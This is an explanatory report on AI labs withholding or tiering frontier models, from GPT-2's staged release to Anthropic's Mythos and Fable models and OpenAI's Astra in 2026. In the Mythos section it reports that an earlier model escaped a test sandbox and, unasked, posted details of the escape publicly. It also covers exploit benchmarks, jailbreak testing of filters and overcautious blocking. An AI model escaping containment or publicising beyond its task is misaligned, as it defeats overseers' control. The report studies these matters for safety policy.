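# Whether AI labs have entered a lasting phase of withholding their most capable models

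## What release and withholding mean, and how labs released models until 2025

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and each company decides who may use a new model and when. In the years after OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, companies usually released new models to nearly everyone soon after building them. In 2026, several companies announced models and then restricted, delayed or cancelled their release, citing safety. People disagree about whether this is a lasting change in how companies develop and release frontier AI.

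Some of the dispute comes from the word "release". A model is generally available when anyone who signs up or pays can use it, through an app or an interface for programmers. Withholding is a developer's decision not to make a finished or nearly finished model generally available, and it can have three outcomes. In a delayed release, the same model becomes generally available later. In a tiered release, the developer gives the public a limited version and gives vetted users, such as security firms, a fuller one. In a non-release, no version of the model ever leaves the company.

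When people say that AI labs no longer publish their best models, they could mean that labs delay them, release them in tiers or don't release them at all, and the claim may be true of one and false of the others. After a delay, the public gets the whole model some months late. Under tiers, most people get a current model with certain abilities missing. With a non-release, they never get that model. A delay looks like a non-release until the model comes out, and the company itself may not have decided which it will be. The number of non-releases also depends on whether one counts models or abilities. If a company shelves a model and sells an equally capable successor six months later, the shelved model is a non-release, even though the public gets the same abilities after a wait.

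### Research, weights and access

A developer can publish a paper on how it built a model and what the model can do. It can publish the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Others can run and modify a model with open weights, and the developer cannot recall it. Or the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer access, letting users send in text and get the model's answers back. A developer can do any of these without the others, and companies have tried most of the combinations.

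In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted release choices into six levels, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement or a paper | Google's image generator Imagen, DeepMind's language model Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Larger or fuller versions, step by step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
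| Hosted | A website or chat window on the developer's servers | ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A programming interface (API) on which others can build products | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM and GPT-J, from research collectives |

Toward the open end of the gradient, outsiders can audit and study a system more easily, but the developer has less control over harm. Solaiman treated gating as a separate choice, since a website, an API or a download can be open to everyone or only to people the developer has approved. A tiered release does both, with one version open to everyone and another limited to approved users. The gradient doesn't show how access changes over time or how long a developer waits before release. Solaiman placed each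 system by its original form of release, so GPT-2 is listed as "staged" although anyone can download it today, and a model kept private for a year before launch would look the same as one released immediately.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why a developer who worries about misuse would stop in the middle of the gradient. Shevlane treats a model as both information, a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that people can use. A developer who publishes the weights gives away both. Under structured access, users get the tool without the information needed to rebuild or alter it. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, either through software (training the model to avoid certain tasks) or through procedure (vetting applicants). Modification and reproduction controls stop users from removing the use controls, and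 the simplest is to keep the weights on the developer's own servers.

Shevlane argued that a developer cannot get the same result by publishing some of the information and hiding the rest. He wrote that no amount of information about a dual-use technology lets users do only good with it. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that its makers found often gave biased or offensive answers. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. A developer also cannot take back information or stop its recipients from passing it on. According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), once a copy is downloaded, the developer can no longer monitor its use, cut off the user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. They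 cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI had faced this choice well before either framework existed. On 14 February 2019 the company, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model. Such a program is trained to predict the next word of a text, so it can continue any opening a user types. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, and was trained on 8 million web pages. By OpenAI's account, it took a few tries to get a good sample. GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on topics common in its training data, and it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

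OpenAI released a technical paper, some code and a much smaller version of the model with *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing.

OpenAI did not call GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" in its announcement or in its follow-up posts of August and November, though it is remembered as having done so. It wrote that the decision was an experiment and that it was not sure the decision was right. The stronger phrase appeared in the press a day after the announcement, in Cockburn's (2019) article for The Independent, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. The Next Web blamed the headlines, more than the reporting beneath them, for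 a public belief that had no basis in fact. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, a 2026 article on Anthropic's decision to limit its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, still presents the phrase as a quotation from OpenAI. People who cite GPT-2 as a lab's false alarm are therefore attributing to OpenAI a more definite claim than the one it published.

The February announcement also did not include a plan to release the model in steps. OpenAI committed only to discussing its strategy publicly after six months. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion. In May it added the idea of a staged release, in which it would publish a family of models one after another and watch the effects of each before publishing the next. By November it was describing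 the whole episode as a staged release that had started in February. In the terms set out above, a withholding with no stated end became a delayed release after about three months.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version open to all | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

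OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later restated them. The full release came 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, four research institutions had early access to the larger models to study their risks, some under a legal agreement that OpenAI later published as a template.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described three sets of measurements from those months in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, a report for OpenAI published in August and expanded in November.

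To look for misuse, Solaiman and colleagues monitored websites and forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it, and those people showed little understanding of the technology. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed it to press attention after the announcement, which means the warning itself had drawn some of the interest in misuse. They acknowledged that their method could miss governments and competent criminal groups, which do not plan on public forums. Also, the public had nothing larger than the 355-million-parameter version until 20 August, so the lack of observed misuse that spring and summer could not show what people would have done with the full model. A partner's experiment was less reassuring. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute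 of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 further on anarchist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and far-right texts, and each copy soon produced propaganda in the vocabulary of its sources.

OpenAI's August post included a first result on credibility from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. But a person had picked the better samples, which favored the model. For the November report, Kreps and McCain removed this manual selection. They had each model continue the first sentence of a Times article about a North Korean cargo ship, used a program to clean 300 outputs per model, and showed them to 200 respondents per model, who rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter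 model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. No respondent indicated that they thought the story lacked a human author.

OpenAI cited the full model's small gain over the 774-million-parameter model, which was already public, as a reason to release it. The argument is sound as a comparison of the two models, but it doesn't show that the text was harmless, and it rests on one news story and paid online respondents. The averages also hide a difference in the best samples, since 19 of the 200 readers gave the full model top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the smaller one.

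OpenAI had less success with detection. On an even mix of GPT-2 and human text, where guessing would score 50%, a simple classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. A better detector reached about 95% on the full model, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9%. If a detector errs equally often on both kinds of text, it wrongly flags 50,000 of every million human-written posts at 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 at 99.9%. OpenAI released the model even though readers found its text convincing and no one could reliably detect it. The reasons for release were that no misuse had been observed and that others were developing similar models anyway.

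By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University spent about $50,000 on cloud computing for their version and published it in late August, partly to show that it could be done. Some organisations followed OpenAI in limiting releases. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released their news-writing model Grover in steps, and Hugging Face, a company that distributes language models, withheld some of its own models.

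For about the last ten weeks before the final release, OpenAI was withholding a model while a similar one was already public. In its post on the release, OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had come out since August and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case.

### What supporters and critics concluded

Supporters of staged release mostly valued the time it allowed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes GPT-2's staged release as meant to give "time to test for bias, time to prepare for misuse", and time for society to adjust. To improve on OpenAI's method, it also proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing access over unflattering results. The Gradient's 2019 essay *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the approach on principle,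 arguing that AI research could not go on sustainably unless developers weighed misuse before they released anything. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release "a useful experiment" in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He said it had shown how many subtle things a lab has to get right.

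Critics objected for different reasons. VentureBeat pointed out that other researchers could not fully verify or replicate the results without the model. This mattered in a field used to open code, and within days The Gradient published an appeal titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. EFF, the American digital-rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticized how it did so, warning against hinting at danger without evidence. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the gradual process, which his own institute had adopted, but doubted that it had needed "all the fanfare".

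Cohen, one of the Brown replicators, made a more practical objection. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding slowed research into countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because a model like GPT-2 was the best available tool for detecting its own text. His argument was plausible in August but somewhat weaker by November. Solaiman and colleagues had found that a detector built on a different model, RoBERTa, beat one built on a GPT-2 of equal capacity. Since May, outside researchers had also had some 250,000 samples of text from each size of GPT-2, including the sizes they could not run. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, made the objection that has held up best. Huyen thought the staged release was of little use in this case because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful later as a precedent.

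OpenAI's view of the episode later changed. Its early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* described GPT-2's release as a case of "outsized caution". The company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all mental work) to arrive in one sudden jump, and had treated weak systems as rehearsals for that moment. Miles Brundage, who had helped to decide GPT-2's release and had since left the company, rejected this account. He said that no part of the decision had rested on the idea of a sudden jump, and that the step-by-step release had foreshadowed OpenAI's later practice (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He feared that the new history set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps shipping unless someone shows overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

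The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the motive. The announcement focuses on spam, fake news and impersonation, and does not mention a leap to general intelligence. His claim about foreshadowing fits the period from May onwards better than February, when OpenAI had not yet promised any steps. Neither side's account settles whether the caution was worthwhile. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time and later a co-founder of Anthropic, returned to the matter in an essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, summarised it with the traders' saying that markets can stay irrational longer than an investor can stay solvent. In other words, someone can be right about what is coming but badly wrong about when. Willison also noted that, by then, training a GPT-2-class model from scratch cost about $20.

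### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek R1

Staged release of weights did not become standard practice. OpenAI chose not to publish the weights of GPT-3, a far larger successor to GPT-2, and in June 2020 began offering the model through an API. Users needed approval, as did developers who wanted to build applications on it. Shevlane described this as an early example of structured access and noted that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial and partly a fear of uses such as mass-produced disinformation. Both motives were reasons to choose the same arrangement, so it is hard to say how much the fear influenced the decision.

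The change also shifted what people meant by "release." In 2019, critics of how OpenAI handled GPT-2 wanted the weights and the code, and by that standard OpenAI never released GPT-3. A few years later, people considered a model released once they could use it, so GPT-3 counted as released in 2020. Comparisons between GPT-2 and later cases need to account for this change in meaning.

Offering its models through an API let OpenAI see how people used them. The company later wrote that misuse often differed from what it had feared most, and that it had learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone. That experience became a standing argument for releasing models early.

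Other large companies kept their models more closed. In her survey of releases up to 2022, Solaiman found that limits on access to language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay open, while larger ones tended to be closed, especially those from big companies. Google and DeepMind, both part of Alphabet, had the most fully closed models. They published papers on Imagen and Gopher but gave the public neither the weights nor a way to try the models. OpenAI more often restricted access to its models than closed them fully. Solaiman suggested that larger models may have been closed more often because powerful models call for more safeguards, or because more large companies had become able to build such models and keep them to themselves. Her charts don't show which explanation is right, and she did not claim that the charts were complete.

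Staged releases could also fail to keep weights private. In 2022 Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service began.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022, drew the industry towards fast and wide access. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and gave paying ChatGPT users access the same day. Its technical report left out the model's size, architecture, training data and computing power, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders therefore had a product but very little research, whereas with Imagen they had a research paper but no product. If openness means what a lab tells other scientists, the leading companies had closed up by 2023, three years before the cases now in dispute, but if it means what the public can use, they had never been so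 open.

The Decoder describes the custom that took hold in these years as securing a model and then shipping it. Before a launch, testers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, engineers trained it to refuse, and the company wrote a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and release decision. This is a fair description of access, but it omits that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still kept the weights of their strongest models private. Withholding in the 2019 sense had become too common to attract notice.

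Other companies nevertheless shared their models' weights. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies were circulating freely within about a week. That July, Meta released its successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers, along with a paper on the training method. DeepSeek did not release the training data, so R1 counts as downloadable rather than fully open on Solaiman's gradient. The American government had allowed open weights to spread. According to Toh and Jain, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build up the capacity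 to monitor them.

By early 2025 OpenAI was calling its approach "iterative deployment", in which it released a system, learned from how people used it, and applied those lessons to make the next one safer. Critics thought this amounted to experimenting on the public. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts might expose people to harmful capabilities before the developer had dealt with them. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, so that experience with one model carries over to the next. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future models would differ so little from earlier ones.

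## Claude Mythos Preview and its public version

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. About fifty organisations could use it, and only for computer security. Nine weeks later Anthropic made a model of the same class generally available, with filters meant to stop people from using it for hacking. Because the case now includes a public version and two further updates, it shows fairly clearly what Anthropic withheld, from whom and for how long.

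### The decision of 7 April

In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic attributed its decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and, in many cases, turn them into working attacks with little human help. The same ability can help defenders repair weak points and help attackers break in.

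Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, a post on Anthropic's security research site, that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn a flaw into a complete attack, and that this was one of the primary motives for the restricted rollout.

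Anthropic's own safety policy did not require the restriction. A footnote in the system card states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed whether the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, whether it could help them make new ones, whether it might act against its users' intentions, and whether it could automate research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but hacking was not one of the four areas assessed. Anthropic therefore imposed the restriction, and later ended it, at its own discretion.

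The card also describes alarming behaviour by earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a closed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its escape on several obscure public websites. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, since people give a more capable model harder tasks and watch it less closely. Anthropic restricted the model because outsiders might misuse it, and did not cite alignment risk as its reason. Its own staff had been using an early version widely since 24 February, after a 24-hour internal review.

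Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of the partner programme, that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but eventually wanted to let users deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". Before that it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. Unlike OpenAI when it first withheld GPT-2, Anthropic named a condition for release, though it set no date and would itself judge when the condition was met.

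### The evidence for the danger

Anthropic's most striking result came from a test on the Firefox web browser. Opus 4.6 had earlier found a set of crashes in Firefox 147, which Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed in version 148. Anthropic then built a test from the old version. It sorted the crashes into 50 groups and gave the model five attempts starting from each group, 250 in all. For a full score, the model had to make Firefox run code of the model's choosing.

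Anthropic reported on its security research site that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partial control 29 more times. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. If the 181 successes come from the 250 trials the system card describes, Mythos Preview's success rate was 72%.

The system card says Anthropic ran the test on part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer, and without its other defences. A real attacker would have to get past those as well. Nearly every successful run relied on the same two flaws, so the model did not find 181 different ways in. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It used four distinct flaws altogether, while Opus 4.6 could use one, unreliably. The 181 is best read as a measure of how reliably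 the model can exploit such flaws, which its predecessor could hardly do at all.

The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a public benchmark built from known flaws in real open-source software. The model gets a general description of a flaw and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the 1,507 tasks with one try at each, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. This fits what Cheng and colleagues described, because CyberGym tests whether a model can locate a weakness, which Opus 4.6 could already do fairly well. A third test, Cybench, was no longer useful because Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges Anthropic used in every one of ten attempts.

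None of these tests involves a whole attack. To test one, testers use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must move from machine to machine to reach a set goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network with weak defences in three of ten attempts.

The system card describes similar tests by an unnamed outside partner. The model was the first frontier model to finish attacking one of the partner's simulated networks, a task the partner estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. The partner had built in weaknesses that are common in real companies, such as outdated software and reused passwords. But nobody was defending the network, and it lacked many of the security tools a careful company would have. Anthropic claimed only that the model could autonomously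 attack small, poorly secured company networks. The model failed in another simulation, of the systems that run industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

These failures may understate what the model can do. Its results were still improving when it reached the cap on how much text it could process, so a better-funded attacker might have got further. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported that AISI had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of the institute's ranges.

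The tests show a large jump in a dangerous skill within one generation of models. They are weaker evidence of how much damage the model would have done in public hands, because they left out defenders. Anthropic also reported flaws that the model had found in real software, which partly fills that gap. By the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers had repaired both by the time Anthropic announced them.

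### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven named partners were the cloud and software companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced.

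Partners could use the model only for security work. Anthropic ran programs that monitored for signs of misuse but did not block anything, because a defender testing a system often has to do what an attacker would do. At this stage, protection depended on choosing users carefully.

The programme was meant to give defenders a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected other companies to build models with similar skills in 6 to 12 months. Some of those companies might release their models without safeguards. If defenders could find and repair the worst flaws first, attackers would have less to exploit. In the same post, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The programme was still small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations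 and researchers that Anthropic estimated would probably need such tools eventually.

A head start of this kind offers protection only to the extent that people use it to fix the flaws they find.

### How much defenders have fixed

Little public information is available on repairs to the partners' own software. In its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, but it gave only examples of repairs, not a total. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with over five times the usual number of patches.

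Open-source software is easier to track because Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it reports to the volunteers and companies who maintain it. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November. The last two rows below are derived from the others.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
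| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled in those five months, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. In May, Anthropic said this was because the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports.

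The count covers flaws found by all Claude models, so it overstates what Mythos Preview achieved. It probably misses some repairs, because maintainers do not always announce them. Patches also protect only the users who install them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings by November and confirmed 94% as real.

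In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, complained on 8 June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. The first complaint was accurate for open-source software and is only a little less so now, though it does not apply to Mozilla. The second is harder to judge. Anthropic has an ordinary reason for secrecy, because the industry custom is to withhold details for up to 90 days so that users can update first. It also publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that it did not alter the record. But until the details come out, outsiders cannot tell how serious the unpatched flaws are.

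Anthropic's headline figures depend on how severe the flaws are. VulnCheck, a company that researches software vulnerabilities, has questioned whether they are as severe as Claude rated them, and Anthropic's own figures from May show that Claude rated many of them too high. Reviewers examined 1,752 open-source flaws that Claude had rated as serious and agreed in 62% of cases. Most of the rest were real but less dangerous, and about 9% were not valid findings.

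Mythos Preview looks less essential when compared with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, which companies used to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Anthropic said that a company repairing its own software can move much faster than volunteers who get reports from outside, and that public models miss the most sophisticated flaws. Even so, much of the work defenders needed to do in those months was possible without Mythos Preview, and much of the delay had to do with a shortage of people.

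### The release of 9 June

On 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. The two models have the same weights, but Anthropic added filters to Fable 5 and lifted some of them for Mythos 5, which went first to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic charged $10 for every million tokens a customer sent to either model and $50 for every million it produced, 60% less than for Mythos Preview.

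The filters are classifiers, separate AI programs that check what users ask for. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, Fable 5 does not answer it. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, automatically answers instead, and the user gets a notice of the switch. Programmers who use the model through its API do not get the automatic switch by default, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair.

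Anthropic set the filters to cover much more than hacking. They catch most requests about biology and chemistry, because the company was no longer sure that blocking a short list of weapons questions was enough. They also limit Anthropic's rivals by catching some work on building frontier AI models and attempts at distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers.

For hacking, the public gets the older model's level of ability. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on security tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher than both and modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) sums up the arrangement fairly in its headline, although the model still has the abilities and filters keep the public from using them.

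Other users gave up much less. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 worked as well as Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, noted that even with the switch to Opus 4.8 enabled, Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking of AI models, by four points. But the 95% figure is an average across all users, and a biologist or security engineer would trigger the switch far more often than a lawyer.

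On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that to its knowledge no developer, itself included, had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June it wrote that its safeguards were now "robust enough", but it did not explain what had changed. Part of the explanation may be that it settled for less precise safeguards. On 2 June it had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and a week later it released filters that it admitted were imprecise. It had put an early release ahead of accuracy, and Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic executive conceding that some harmless requests would be blocked at first.

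Several kinds of test provided evidence that the filters were strong. In one, where nobody tried to get around them, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the filters that works for almost any request, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. But AISI made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not rule out a universal jailbreak completely, and said it aimed to make one slow and costly enough to catch in time. To help with that, it began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days.

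Someone who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview first had to get into an approved organisation. Anyone with an account can use Fable 5, which also has the dangerous skills, and only its filters block access to them. In Shevlane's terms, Anthropic moved from controlling use mainly by vetting people to controlling it mainly by software, and it could make the model widely available only by relying on that software to work.

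### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

The two-version arrangement has lasted, apart from a suspension the US government ordered in June. Anthropic has updated both versions twice, each time loosening the filters on the public version without removing them.

| Date in 2026 | For everyone | For vetted users | Change to the public filters, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview | No public version |
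| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Hacking and most biology and chemistry go to Opus 4.8 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions; about 60% fewer on security for some users |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | About 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Customers had pushed for the September change. The head of one company that routes requests between AI models told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. An overcautious filter costs Anthropic sales, so the company has a steady incentive to narrow it. A narrower filter can be more accurate or just weaker, and the percentages in the table do not show which. Anthropic said the November pair's security and biology safeguards were as robust as before,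 Goel reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. The 55% figure, from the company's early testing, appears in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

Fable 5.2 still blocks most security tasks, but people who need to do them can apply for Mythos 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes separate application routes for security and for the life sciences. Access is more open than in April, when Anthropic chose the partners itself.

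### Which of the three outcomes this was

The case as a whole is a tiered release that began with a delay. Mythos Preview alone fits none of the three outcomes neatly. It was not a non-release, because outside organisations used it, nor strictly a delayed release, because the public never got that model. Anthropic replaced it with a slightly stronger successor, which it sold to everyone in a limited form.

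Public access is easier to judge by ability than by model. For coding, research and office work, the public waited 63 days, less than a quarter of the wait for the full GPT-2. For hacking, the public was still waiting on 9 November, 216 days after the announcement, and Anthropic had given no date for lifting the block. For biology, the filters have become much narrower, but researchers still have to apply for full access. Mythos Preview therefore supports the claim that the public no longer gets the best models, but only for a few dangerous skills and not for most of what people use these models for.

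The tiers now also apply to models other than the one that prompted them. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model when the episode began, had no filters that blocked hacking requests. On 6 October the company reorganised its access scheme for security professionals into three levels and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. The scheme offers reduced filtering on Mythos 5.1 and also on two models that Anthropic sells for everyday work, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

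## Other models that were restricted or shelved in 2026

OpenAI, Google and Meta also restricted or delayed new models in 2026, OpenAI more than once. Some were specialised models for a small group of experts, and one was a flagship that reached paying customers two weeks late. The clearest example of a model being withheld is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled on safety grounds and never sold. OpenAI objected to how the model behaved, whereas Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it.

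### Specialised models for vetted users

In April, the month of the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI offered two models only to vetted users. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of its general model GPT-5.4 for computer security, and GPT-Rosalind was a model for research in the life sciences. The worry in both fields is misuse. Biology, like hacking, can be used to help or to harm, since some of the knowledge that goes into a medicine would also help a person make a poison.

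These two models are weaker evidence of a change in practice than Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model better than anything Anthropic sold, and Anthropic kept it from nearly everyone. OpenAI built its two variants for specialists, so a lawyer or an office worker lost little by going without them. OpenAI still withheld them, because most people could not get them, but their main effect was to give some experts more than the public had.

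OpenAI continued both model lines. *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026), published on 5 November, introduced a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. Security workers apply for it through Daybreak, an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card addendum for the model GPT-Rosalind-6.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship, had reached the Critical level for computer security. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its system for rating dangerous abilities. The company paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, then released the model 27 days after the announcement. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the release for TechRadar in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, whose headline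 described the model as released "anyway".

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, called Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that, given suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and develop new attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of similar abilities. OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations first, planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days, and restricted the model's strongest cyber functions. The release was tiered almost from the start, without the nine-week gap that preceded Fable 5.

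Astra refuses advanced hacking requests from ordinary users. OpenAI also trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Defenders in Daybreak can apply for fewer refusals.

OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". To address misalignment, it added monitoring to all outside work in which Astra uses tools, which requires significant computing power. Fast Company Middle East reported that these checks can stop activity that may be unauthorised but can also pause legitimate work. OpenAI called alignment, or training the model to behave as people intend, its "primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer.

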